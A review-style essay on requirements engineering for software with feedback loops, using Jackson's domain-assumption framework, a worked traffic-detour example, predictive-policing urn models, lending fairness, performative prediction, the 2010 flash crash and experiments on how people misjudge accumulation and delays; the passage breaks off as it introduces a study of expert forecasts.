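# Requirements for systems with feedback loops: why developers miss long-term harms, and how such harms can be elicited, specified and tested

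## What requirements assume about the world, and how feedback changes it

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with what should be true in the world once people use a system, and what the software must do to bring that about. Elicitation means finding out what the requirements are, from people, documents and analysis. Specification means stating precisely what the software must do at its boundary with the world. Validation means checking that the requirements, and the system built to them, serve the people the system affects.

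In a feedback loop, a system's output changes its environment and thereby its own later input. For example, a score for overdose risk can change how patients behave, police patrols guided by a prediction change the arrest records used for the next prediction, and users' ratings change the chatbot they rate. Harm from a feedback loop can build up slowly in a system that passed every test at launch, because of what its specification assumes about the world.

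### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the machine, which is the computer and the software that developers write for it, from the environment, which is everything outside the software that the software affects or takes input from. In a lift system, the environment includes the shaft, motor, doors and passengers. A requirement is a condition in the environment that the customer wants the system to bring about or preserve, such as the car coming to the floor where someone has pressed the button.

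The software cannot move the car directly. It can switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, so the specification covers only switches and sensors. The software sets the motor to "up", switches it on, waits until the sensor at the floor comes on, and switches the motor off. Whether the car then stands level with the floor depends on the equipment. In Jackson's example, the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch short. The 8-inch travel is a domain assumption, a statement about how the environment behaves. The specification relies on such assumptions to meet the requirement.

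Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson put the connection into one line in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", also of 1997:

K, S ⊢ R

K stands for the domain assumptions ("domain knowledge" in the paper), S for the specification and R for the requirements. The sign ⊢ means that R can be deduced from K and S together, with no further knowledge of the environment. In Zave's summary, the paper's message is that only the environment matters for requirements.

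Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes Zave and Jackson's five conditions for requirements work to be complete. First, the customer has accepted the requirements (R). Second, someone has checked the domain assumptions (K) and found them true of the environment. Third, the specification (S) does not constrain the environment, refers only to events and states that the environment shares with the machine, and does not refer to the future. Fourth, a proof shows that K and S together imply R. Fifth, a proof shows that K and S do not contradict each other. The last two conditions are matters of logic, but the truth of K rests on an informal check, and none of the five conditions specifies when developers should repeat it.

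### An argument that expires

Take an invented case. A route-planning app covers a town where the main road often jams and a residential street, Mill Lane, offers a way round. The developers and the town agree on the following:

- Requirement: no more than 200 cars an hour use Mill Lane.
- Specification: when the queue on the main road exceeds five minutes, the app offers Mill Lane to every driver who asks for a route; at other times it never does.
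- Domain assumptions: at most 60 cars an hour use Mill Lane without advice from the app, and at most 100 drivers an hour ask the app for a route past the junction.

Even if every driver who asks takes the detour, the two assumptions limit traffic on Mill Lane to 60 + 100 = 160 cars an hour, which is below the required maximum of 200. At launch, 80 drivers an hour ask, both assumptions are true and every test passes. Because the detour saves time, drivers tell their colleagues about it, and the number who ask grows by 10% each month. In the third month it reaches 106 an hour, which makes the second assumption false. Nobody on Mill Lane notices, since the street still carries no more than 166 cars an hour. In the sixth month, 142 drivers an hour ask, the total passes 200 and the requirement fails.

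The code still meets its specification, and the deduction is still valid. But one of its premises is no longer true, because the app worked well.

The growth in this example comes from a reinforcing loop, a feedback loop that amplifies a change. Detours save time, which attracts more drivers, who take more detours. This is also called positive feedback, though "positive" doesn't mean the effect is good. A balancing loop, or negative feedback, counteracts a change. Mill Lane also has a balancing loop, because each extra car slows the street, so the detour saves less time and fewer drivers ask for it.

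Neither kind of loop is good or bad in itself. *Requirements Engineering for Feedback Loops in Software-Intensive Systems* (Kang and Meira-Góes, 2022) gives sound amplification at a concert as an example of a reinforcing loop that people build on purpose. Kang and Meira-Góes worry about unintended reinforcing loops that run for a long time without interruption, because their effects on the environment can become hard to contain or reverse. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes balancing loops as sources of both stability and resistance. Control engineers use balancing loops to hold a quantity at a chosen level. A balancing loop that nobody designed holds the quantity at the level where the pressures on it cancel out, which on Mill Lane could be 350 cars an hour.

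The excess traffic is a delayed harm, meaning that it appears only after the system has run for some time. It is also an emergent effect, meaning that it arises from interactions between parts and can't be seen by examining any part alone. Someone who inspected only the app would find correct route advice, and someone who interviewed a single driver would hear about a sensible detour.

### Did the original relation overlook this?

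The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that takes its definitions from the "Four dark corners" paper, defines a domain assumption as describing the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine". Jackson says that assertions about the environment must describe it as it will be once the system is in operation, so describing the world before launch is not enough. He adds that operation may change the environment in ways that are very hard to predict, and gives traffic patterns and human habits and skills as notorious examples. If the prediction fails, he warns, developers are left with assertions that "prove eventually to be false".

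So the relation between K, S and R still holds when there is feedback, but K becomes much harder to write, because the developers have to predict how people will respond to a system they have not yet used. Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs change over time, made a similar point in 1980 about programs that mechanise a human activity. In the passage that *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020) reproduces, he describes such a program as part of the world it models, so the model has to include the program itself and the consequences of running it.

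*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) restates the relation for machine learning and distinguishes three repairs when an assumption fails: developers can change the specification, refine the requirement, or revise the stated assumptions to show where the argument still holds. On Mill Lane, revising the assumptions would mean writing "valid up to 140 requests an hour" into the documents, which would not reduce traffic. Changing the specification so that the app offers the detour to at most 140 drivers an hour seems better, because the requirement would no longer depend on how many people ask. But it would still depend on the other assumption, the 60 cars an hour, and that number also begins to rise once drivers who learned the detour from the app take it without asking.

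### A model with five parts

To reason about chains like this one, developers need a description of the environment that includes how it responds to the system. *Towards Safe ML-Based Systems in Presence of Feedback Loops* (Biswas, She and Kang, 2023) proposed a five-part description for systems built around a machine-learning (ML) model, which learns its behaviour from training data instead of following hand-written rules. A 2025 paper by She and colleagues refined this description. The main example in the 2023 paper is NarxCare, software that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score from 000 to 999 for a patient's risk of an opioid overdose.

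| Part | What it does | Opioid scoring | Mill Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML model | Turns input data into a prediction | Computes the risk score | Predicts the queue on the main road |
| Decision maker | Turns the prediction into a decision, following some policy | Doctor or pharmacist, who decides what to prescribe or dispense | The rule for offering the detour |
| Environment state | Holds the relevant properties of the population at one moment | Patients' ages, opioid use, pharmacy visits | Who uses the app, who knows the detour, how many cars are on each road |
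| Shift function | Gives the next state, from the present state and the decision | Patients without medicine try another pharmacy | Drivers who saved time ask again and tell others |
| Projection | Picks out the part of the state that reaches the system as input | Prescription and pharmacy records | Requests and positions from phones that run the app |

The parts form a cycle. The model takes the projection of the current state q and makes a prediction, which the decision maker uses to make a decision d. The shift function takes q and d and returns the next state q′, from which the cycle repeats. A trace is a record of the successive states of the system and environment. A delayed harm is a violation that is absent from the early part of a trace but present later.

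Biswas and colleagues describe how opioid scoring could follow this cycle. A doctor prescribes less than a patient needs. The patient, now in more pain, tries another doctor or pays cash at another pharmacy. The software counts such behaviour towards a higher score, and the next doctor or pharmacist refuses treatment. They present this as a possibility and do not estimate how many patients it has happened to. Much of the trouble comes from the projection. The data they list include visits and payment methods but not pain, so in the model's input a patient's reaction to an earlier decision looks the same as evidence of risk.

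The two versions of the model handle uncertainty differently. In the 2023 version the shift function was deterministic, so a state and a decision completely fixed the next state, though according to a footnote a stochastic model would usually suit better. In the later version the function gives a probability distribution over the possible next states, which can be written as q′ ~ shift(q, d). In the lending example, it draws the change in an applicant's credit score from one normal distribution after an approval and from another after a rejection. An analyst who does not know the true averages and spreads can try several. The projection is also random, because the mix of people who apply next depends on human behaviour and economic conditions. The later version also separates the quantities that developers can set, such as the score above which the bank approves a loan, from those they can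 only observe, such as how far a default lowers a credit score.

In terms of K, S ⊢ R, a shift function is itself a domain assumption. For Mill Lane, it would replace "at most 100 drivers an hour ask" with "the number who ask grows by a tenth a month for as long as the detour saves time". The new assumption is better because it allows for the app's effect, but it can still be wrong, as She and colleagues accept. They think an approximate model is enough to find out which design decisions and environmental factors matter, but they do not offer it as a forecast for a particular place.

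### What a test at launch examines

An ordinary test of an ML model covers only part of the cycle. The tester runs the model on data gathered before launch and compares its output with the right answers, which leaves the shift function untested.

How ML projects state their targets can encourage this. For *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry, about how they deal with requirements. One, with over twenty years of experience, said he considered predictive power a functional requirement, and the measures that came up in the interviews were accuracy, precision and recall. None of these is a requirement in Jackson's sense, because each describes how a model's output compares with a set of data, not what should become true in the world. Four interviews are enough to show that the habit exists,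 but not how common it is.

Kang and Meira-Góes argue more broadly that most testing and validation tools assume a snapshot of the environment at one point in time, and so cannot properly support reasoning about how a system and its environment interact as the environment changes. Surveys, interviews and prototypes may not close the gap, because stakeholders, the people who have an interest in the system or are affected by it, may be unable to predict the harms they will face over time. They advise working closely with domain experts, such as psychologists for the effects of a social media app on mental health, or sociologists and policy specialists for the long-term effects of racial bias in recidivism. A year later, Biswas and colleagues, including Kang, made the same point about testing but added that even domain experts may not be aware of the harms that could emerge. If they are right,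 working with domain experts is a weaker remedy than it seemed in 2022.

Both are position papers, which argue briefly for a line of research and report no experiments, interviews or surveys. The claim about tools is easier to check, because anyone can look at what a testing method varies. The method of Bennaceur and colleagues generates simulated driving scenarios for an automatic brake, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing, and searches for cases in which the car fails to brake as it should. None of these factors depends on how the car braked earlier. If pedestrians came to trust the brakes and began to step out later and closer, the search would miss this change until someone added it to the scenarios. The method also dismisses as spurious any failure outside the conditions for which the developers intend the system. That is sensible for extreme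 fog, but if the system itself caused the new conditions, the method would discard evidence of a feedback loop. The simulation tool of She and colleagues does run system and environment forward together, so the claim can apply to most tools at best, not to all.

The claim about people needs a different kind of evidence. Neither position paper reports asking stakeholders or experts to predict a system's effects and then comparing their predictions with what happened. Kang and Meira-Góes think the creators of early social media platforms could not reasonably have been expected to predict all the side effects, but that is a judgement in hindsight about one industry. "May not be aware" could describe experts who miss nearly everything or very little. How far developers can rely on elicitation depends on how much those experts miss.

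## How a system that passes its tests does harm over time

An expert would have to foresee different changes in different loops. In some loops, the system's records become less accurate while its predictions still match them. In others, the records are accurate, but the people they describe change. Researchers have analysed several loops in enough detail to show each step between a passed test and the harm.

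### Records that confirm the prediction

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where to send patrols. Some of those records come from residents who call the police, and others from officers who discover a crime while on patrol. The officers' records depend on where the software sent them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the effect of this dependence with an urn model, a standard device in probability theory.

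An urn can model a system that sends one officer to either district A or district B each day. The urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, and the colour of a ball drawn at random decides where the officer goes. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with a new one of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

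Suppose that both districts have the same crime rate, but the records at launch happen to contain six crimes from A and four from B. The officer visits A on 60% of days and finds crime equally often per visit in both districts, so on average 60% of the new records come from A. After the first new record, A's share of the records is 7/11 with probability 0.6 and 6/11 with probability 0.4, which averages exactly 0.6. The average stays at 0.6 after every later record. In the long run the share settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(6,4) distribution, which also has a mean of 0.6, so on average the new records don't correct the initial error.

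In a single city, the split of patrols could settle almost anywhere. B gets most of the patrols in about a quarter of runs, and the split comes within five percentage points of equal in only one run in five. More data at launch does not help if the data are skewed in the same way. With 600 and 400 balls, about 95% of runs settle between 57% and 63% for A. A developer who checked the software against new records would find nothing wrong, because the software predicts that about 60% of recorded incidents will come from A, and about 60% do.

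Ensign and colleagues prove that if two districts have different crime rates, however small the difference, the one with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols in the urn model, with probability 1. In their example, a visit finds crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to the second district on 52% of days, but in the model its share tends towards 100%.

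The theorem describes a limit, though, and the urn can take a very long time to get close to it. A rough calculation that ignores chance suggests that an urn starting with five balls of each colour, with rates of 10% and 11%, would need more than a hundred billion recorded crimes before nine in ten patrols went to the busier district. When the rates are that close, luck in the first weeks matters much more than the difference in crime.

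The process speeds up when the differences are larger. It also speeds up when the software trains only on recent records, because fewer old records then keep the split from changing. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents (609 and 379 at the start), where they estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day. To imitate training on recent records, they gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing in every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first district's share of patrols converged to 100%, although it had only 56.7% of the estimated incidents.

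Calls from residents reduce this error because they do not depend on where the officer is. If the software gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, applying the paper's formula to the Oakland rates gives the first district a share of about 60%, only three points too high. But the formula assumes that residents in every district report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues suspect that this assumption makes the result look better than it should.

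Their correction filters discovered crimes before the software receives them. When an officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball, and the record counts only if that ball has the other colour. If 90% of patrols go to A, the filter drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. If λ is the chance that a visit finds a crime, new records arrive from A in proportion to 0.9 × λ(A) × 0.1 and from B in proportion to 0.1 × λ(B) × 0.9. The patrol shares cancel, so the ratio of new records from A to those from B matches the ratio of the true rates.

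The filter needs no access to the software's inner workings. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol, a commercial program, in 300 simulated runs of one year each. The patrol shares moved around the right ratio with much noise, whereas without the filter they varied widely between runs and did not settle at that ratio. Some noise is unavoidable because the filter discards so much data. At a 90/10 patrol split between two districts with equal crime rates, it discards 82% of the crimes that officers find.

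The correction also depends on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and accept that the correction might then fail. Their model also holds crime rates fixed, so patrols in it neither deter crime nor drive shops away.

The two long-run results are theorems about urns, and the case for applying them to cities relies on simulation. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac modelled what would happen if Oakland used PredPol, combining the city's historical records with a synthetic population of likely drug users. Ensign and colleagues write that this work had shown the problem "empirically", but it did not follow patrols that the software had actually directed.

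### Loans that lower a score

In the urn model crime stays the same and only the records go wrong. A loan changes the borrower. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank that decides on loans by credit score. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by an amount c₊, and defaulting changes it by a negative amount c₋. If the borrower repays with probability ρ, the expected change in score is

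Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

If repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, the expected change for a borrower who repays with probability ρ is Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150, which is positive only if ρ exceeds 2/3. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying loses 15 points on average by getting the loan.

If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits only from applicants with more than an 80% chance of repaying. All of these applicants can also expect their scores to rise. Liu and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. The result holds in this example because the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's. A lender who charged enough interest to profit from borrowers with a 60% chance of repaying would do harm even without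 a fairness rule.

Now the bank must also approve the same share of applicants in both groups, a rule researchers call demographic parity. The numbers in this table are invented, and the score changes and bank losses are the same as above.

| | Group A (100 applicants) | Group B (900 applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Repay with 90% probability | 20 | 540 |
| Repay with 50% probability | 80 | 360 |
| Loans, profit only | 20 | 540 |
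| Loans, equal approval rates | 60 | 540 |
| Average change in score, profit only | +10.5 | +31.5 |
| Average change in score, equal approval rates | −4.5 | +31.5 |

The bank obeys the rule by approving 60% of both groups, because cutting group B to 20% approvals would lose more profit in the large group than it would save in the small one. The extra 40 loans in group A go to people who default half the time. A fairness test at launch would pass because the approval rates are equal, but the average score then falls in group A, which the rule is meant to protect.

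Liu and colleagues plot the average change in a group's score against the share of its applicants who get loans, and call this the outcome curve. The curve rises while loans go to safe borrowers, then falls and can drop below zero. For group A, it peaks when 20% of applicants get loans and crosses zero at 48%. The effect of an equal-approval rule depends on where it puts the group on this curve. Liu and colleagues prove that such a rule can raise the group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

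The same is true of equality of opportunity, which requires the bank to approve the same share of those who would repay in each group. Liu and colleagues prove that in some settings demographic parity lowers scores and equality of opportunity doesn't. In the invented case, equality of opportunity would do worse, with scores falling by almost 8 points on average. Half of the weak applicants in group A would repay, so they count toward the share the bank must approve, but to lend to them the bank also has to lend to the half who wouldn't.

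If the bank underestimates how reliably group A repays, some of the extra loans go to good borrowers, and Liu and colleagues find that fairness rules then cause decline in a narrower range of cases. Their model also assumes that a rejection doesn't affect an applicant's score. In the lending example from She and colleagues, rejected applicants can try other lenders, whose credit checks lower their scores further. Liu and colleagues mention this effect in a footnote and consider it small compared with the effect of a default. If it isn't small, approving more people does less harm than their model implies.

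Liu and colleagues proved their results about decline within a model of one round of lending. They also applied the model to real credit scores from 2003 and got outcomes in line with the theory, but they calculated the changes in score from their formulas and did not follow any borrowers.

They suggest instead raising the group's scores directly, while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying would gain about 19 points on average from a loan that a profit-maximising bank refuses. Finding these applicants requires a good shift function, meaning an accurate model of how a loan affects a borrower.

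### Retraining that settles on a harmful model

Liu and colleagues stop after one round because designers usually know when they will evaluate a system and perhaps redesign it. Many developers simply retrain the model whenever the data have shifted. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked where repeated retraining leads when the model itself causes the shift. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

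Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on the model's predictions. Training picks the parameters with the lowest average loss, where loss measures the error of a prediction. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has itself produced gives the same model back:

θ(stable) = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ(stable))

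Three quantities decide whether retraining gets there.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the parameters move by a distance of 1, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε. Perdomo and colleagues measure that movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
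- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, the least curvature it has around its minimum. A high γ means that the data pin down the best parameters firmly.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ, so if εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round. If ε reaches γ/β, or the loss lacks either property, retraining can fail to converge.

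One example of failure can be read as a traffic forecast. If the forecast puts the chance of a busy road at one half or more, all drivers avoid the road and it is empty. If the forecast is lower, they all take the road and it is busy. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists.

A stable point is not necessarily a good outcome. Perdomo and colleagues work through a coin whose bias depends partly on the predicted bias. Their formula also fits the loan example that opens their paper, in which a bank that expects a default charges more interest and so makes the default more likely. For example, borrowers might have a default risk of 70% if predictions had no effect, with each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% adding 0.2 points to the actual risk. The bank's first model, trained before launch, predicts 70%, and its use leads to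 74% defaults. Developers retrain it to predict 74%, and defaults rise to 74.8%. With further retraining, the predicted and actual default rates both settle at 75%.

The final model is perfectly calibrated, but it causes an extra five in every hundred borrowers with an underlying risk of 70% to default. Borrowers with an underlying risk of 30% get the opposite treatment, and their default rate falls to 25%. The gap between the two groups grows from 40 percentage points to 50, and no comparison of predictions with outcomes would reveal that growth.

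Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss when its own effects on outcomes are included. In their example, the two differ whenever predictions have any effect. Here the optimal model would predict an 83% default rate for the riskier borrowers and raise their actual rate to almost 77%, above the stable level. Its error is lower because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for losses that meet certain conditions, stable and optimal models are close together when the feedback is weak. This is reassuring about accuracy, but a developer can't use it to judge the effect on borrowers, because both definitions count only prediction error.

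The theory also assumes that D(θ) does not change over time, so the same model always produces the same distribution of data. This rules out many slow harms. On Mill Lane, for example, the app stayed the same for six months while the number of drivers who asked for the detour kept growing. To cover such a case, the distribution would have to depend on the previous state as well as on the model, as it does in a shift function.

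The convergence results are theorems. Perdomo and colleagues also simulate loan applicants who change their details to get a better rating. The applicants' data are real, but their responses follow an assumed formula.

### Trading programs that react to each other

A bank that retrains its own model could study the feedback loop because it controls most of the parts. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, however, the loop ran through the programs of many firms at once. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Unlike the urn and the invented bank, the flash crash was observed in a real market, and there is a record of every trade.

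The official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by staff at two American regulators: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The commissions expressed no view on it. According to the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), investors were already nervous about European debt, and standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55% since the morning.

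At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. It set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The same investor had earlier taken more than five hours to complete a sale of the same size, using some manual trading and algorithms that considered price and time.

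The volume rule relies on the domain assumption that when many contracts change hands, the market can absorb many more. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first to buy from the program. They rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon sold again, increasingly to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

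Some simplified arithmetic shows why such a rule can work well for years. Suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and that every contract the program sells adds m trades to the next minute's count. If m is 1, the program's sales settle at about 990 a minute. If m is 5, they settle at about 1,640, and if m is 10, at 9,000. If m is above 11.1 (1 divided by 0.09), they grow without limit. A test in a calm market would cover only low values of m.

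Within four and a half minutes the E-mini fell by more than 5%, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their morning level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then rose, while the selling program continued until about 2:51.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but so many systems paused that some shares had almost no buyers left. Many trades went through at a cent or less, or at as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

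Kang and Meira-Góes use the crash as an example of a software-driven feedback loop but attribute the first sell order to a high-frequency trading company. The regulators' staffs described the seller, without naming it, as a mutual fund complex, and placed high-frequency traders among its first buyers. CNNMoney (2010) noted that the press had widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market. The mistake matters when drawing requirements from the case, because the rule that ignored price was part of an ordinary investor's selling program.

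Researchers and prosecutors have since disputed how much of the crash this order explains. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade of that day and the three days before it. High-frequency traders adjusted their holdings to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the earlier days. The firms that acted as go-betweens never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, less than a tenth of what the investor wanted to sell. These findings fit the idea of an emergent effect rather well, since the market collapsed even though the fastest traders behaved as usual.

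Other accounts explain the crash differently. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer what they call "suggestive evidence" that trading between linked markets broke down, leaving the seller with only the buyers in one of them. In 2015 the American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. In a settlement the CFTC announced in 2016, he admitted to manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. A judge spared him prison in 2020. The authorities maintained that his orders had helped start the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

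He admitted manipulating the market that day, but his admission doesn't show how much of the fall he caused. One of the two economists who conducted the study of linked markets wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause is still not understood. The selling rule and the sequence of trades are well documented, but it is unclear whether the crash would have happened without that rule.

### Why the type of loop decides the remedy

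In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) used dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time, to classify the feedback loops around ML-based decisions. They concluded from earlier studies and a simulated recommender system that different types of loop affect different biases, and that a loop can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias.

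A developer needs to know the type of loop because a remedy for one type can be useless against another. The filter for police records works on the projection from the world to the data. In the invented bank, every record of a repayment or default is correct, so a filter would only throw away good data. The bank has to change whom it lends to instead. Retraining cannot improve the model that predicts 75% defaults, because retraining led it to that prediction. The extra defaults disappear only if a high prediction no longer leads to a high interest rate. No firm could have stopped the fall of the E-mini by testing its own program more thoroughly, but a five-second pause by the exchange, which was outside all the programs, seems to have stopped it.

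Lending also shows how a loop might reduce a bias. If a bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay and a fairness rule makes it lend to more of them, the new borrowers repay more often than the bank expected. Those repayments enter the data for the next model, which rates the group higher. But the same rule can lower a group's scores if too many of the additional borrowers default, and before the first loans the bank has only its own, possibly biased, estimate of how many will.

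## How well people and domain experts foresee delayed effects

Before launch, developers have to rely on judgement about how a feedback loop will develop, such as the bank's guess about defaults or a consultant's opinion. To measure such judgement, some researchers gave people games and short exercises about systems far simpler than a credit market. Others asked experts for forecasts and later compared them with the results.

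### Players who forget what they have ordered

The beer distribution game is a board game from MIT that teaches management students how supply chains behave. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and they may not talk to each other. Each week they fill incoming orders and order more beer from the next player up the chain. The beer takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each week, a case in stock costs $0.50 and a case owed to a customer costs $1. The team with the lowest total cost wins.

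Sterman (1987; journal version 1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games with 44 players, who included MIT students and company executives. Customers ordered four cases a week until week 5, when demand rose to eight cases and stayed there. Orders nevertheless swung up and down along the whole supply chain. The factory's orders rose from 4 to an average peak of 32 cases a week, an increase seven times as large as the increase in customer demand. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule using the same limited information.

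Sterman fitted a rule of this kind to each player's decisions:

orders = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order)

α is the share of a shortfall the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the beer on order the player takes into account. In his simulations, costs were lowest when β was 1. The players' average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 took more than two thirds of the beer on order into account.

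In one game the factory's player had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. The beer took three weeks to arrive, so the player ordered 65% of the shortfall three times before any of it came. If the shortfall had stayed the same, the three orders would have totaled 195% of what the factory needed. The factory's orders peaked at 50 cases a week and its stock later reached 69 cases, while the distributor had cut its orders to about five a week.

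After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then fell, and most blamed the customers for their losses. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the swings. Sterman calls this a misperception of feedback and thinks it keeps people from learning. Players who blame demand want better forecasts, but someone who ignores the beer already on order can still order too much with a perfect forecast. Sterman does not say how many players drew waves. He kept only the 11 games, out of about 48, that had consistent records, a selection he believes slightly favoured the better players.

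Ordering too much could also be reasonable caution, since the players did not know what customers would do next. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, tested this by telling all players the distribution of demand and removing the usual operational causes of the swings. Orders still varied more the closer they were to the factory. However, Fu and Gonzalez found in two experiments that players improved significantly with repeated practice, so the error is not fixed. Developers of a credit score cannot get this kind of practice, because they have only one run, which lasts for years.

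### Inferring a level from its flows

The beer game involves delays and several players, so people may have had too much to keep track of. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) removed these complications in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* They gave 173 students in a graduate course at MIT a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute for 30 minutes.

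The number of people in the store is a stock, a quantity that accumulates the inflow minus the outflow. It grows while more people enter than leave, so the store is fullest at minute 13, where the lines for people entering and leaving cross. Nearly all the students (96%) could read from the graph when most people entered. Only 44% found the minute when the store was fullest, and the most common wrong answer was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Only 31% found the minute when the store was emptiest, although all the students had taken calculus.

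Cronin and colleagues then varied the task to see what would help.

| Change to the task | Participants | Found the fullest minute | Found the emptiest minute | Comparison group (fullest, emptiest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes of data, as a line graph | 63 | 52% | 41% | 44%, 31% |
| The same data as a bar graph | 64 | 69% | 55% | 52%, 41% (line graph) |
| The same data as a table | 78 | 54% | 45% | 47%, 42% (text) |
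| A bathtub or two cars instead of a store | 29 | 31% | 31% | 22%, 17% |
| Permission to leave early if correct, first attempt | 32 | 16% | 13% | 19%, 22% |
| A warm-up exercise | 37 | 27% | 38% | 8%, 16% |

None of these differences was statistically significant at the usual level, though the bar graph and the warm-up came close. The bathtub and car groups had only 13 and 16 members, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The students with an incentive could also hand in their answers, learn which were wrong and try again. More than 80% eventually answered each of the two questions correctly, but some may have found the right minute by elimination. The rest were still wrong when the hour ended.

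The closest Cronin and colleagues came to testing a training course was a warm-up exercise. Ten people entered an empty store each minute and five left, and students had to write down how many were inside after each of five minutes. The correct answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Nearly half the students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5 for every minute.

In a final experiment, 282 students graphed the number of people in the store over time, and 54% drew the right shape. Of the wrong graphs, 71% copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that the graph of a stock has the same shape as the graph of what flows into it.

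Many delayed harms are stocks, so this error matters for requirements. On Mill Lane, the number of drivers who know the detour is a stock. Suppose ten drivers learn it each week and two move away or forget it. If the app then halves its suggestions, only five drivers learn it each week. Someone using the correlation heuristic would expect the number who know the detour to fall, but it still grows by three a week.

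*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the usual tests may hide what participants understand because they rely on graphs with coordinate axes. Format could explain part of the failure, since participants did well with the bar graph, but probably not all of it, since students given a table or plain text did no better than those given a graph. These exercises were also about imaginary stores and bathtubs, and specialists might reason better about a system they have worked with for years.

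### Experts against simple forecasts

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, tested specialists on their own subjects. In May 2020, 86 teams of social scientists forecast 12 measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, for each month of the following year. Each team received 39 months of past data. The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those of 802 lay people who saw the same data, and with three simple methods: the average of past values, a random walk from the latest value, and a straight line through past values.

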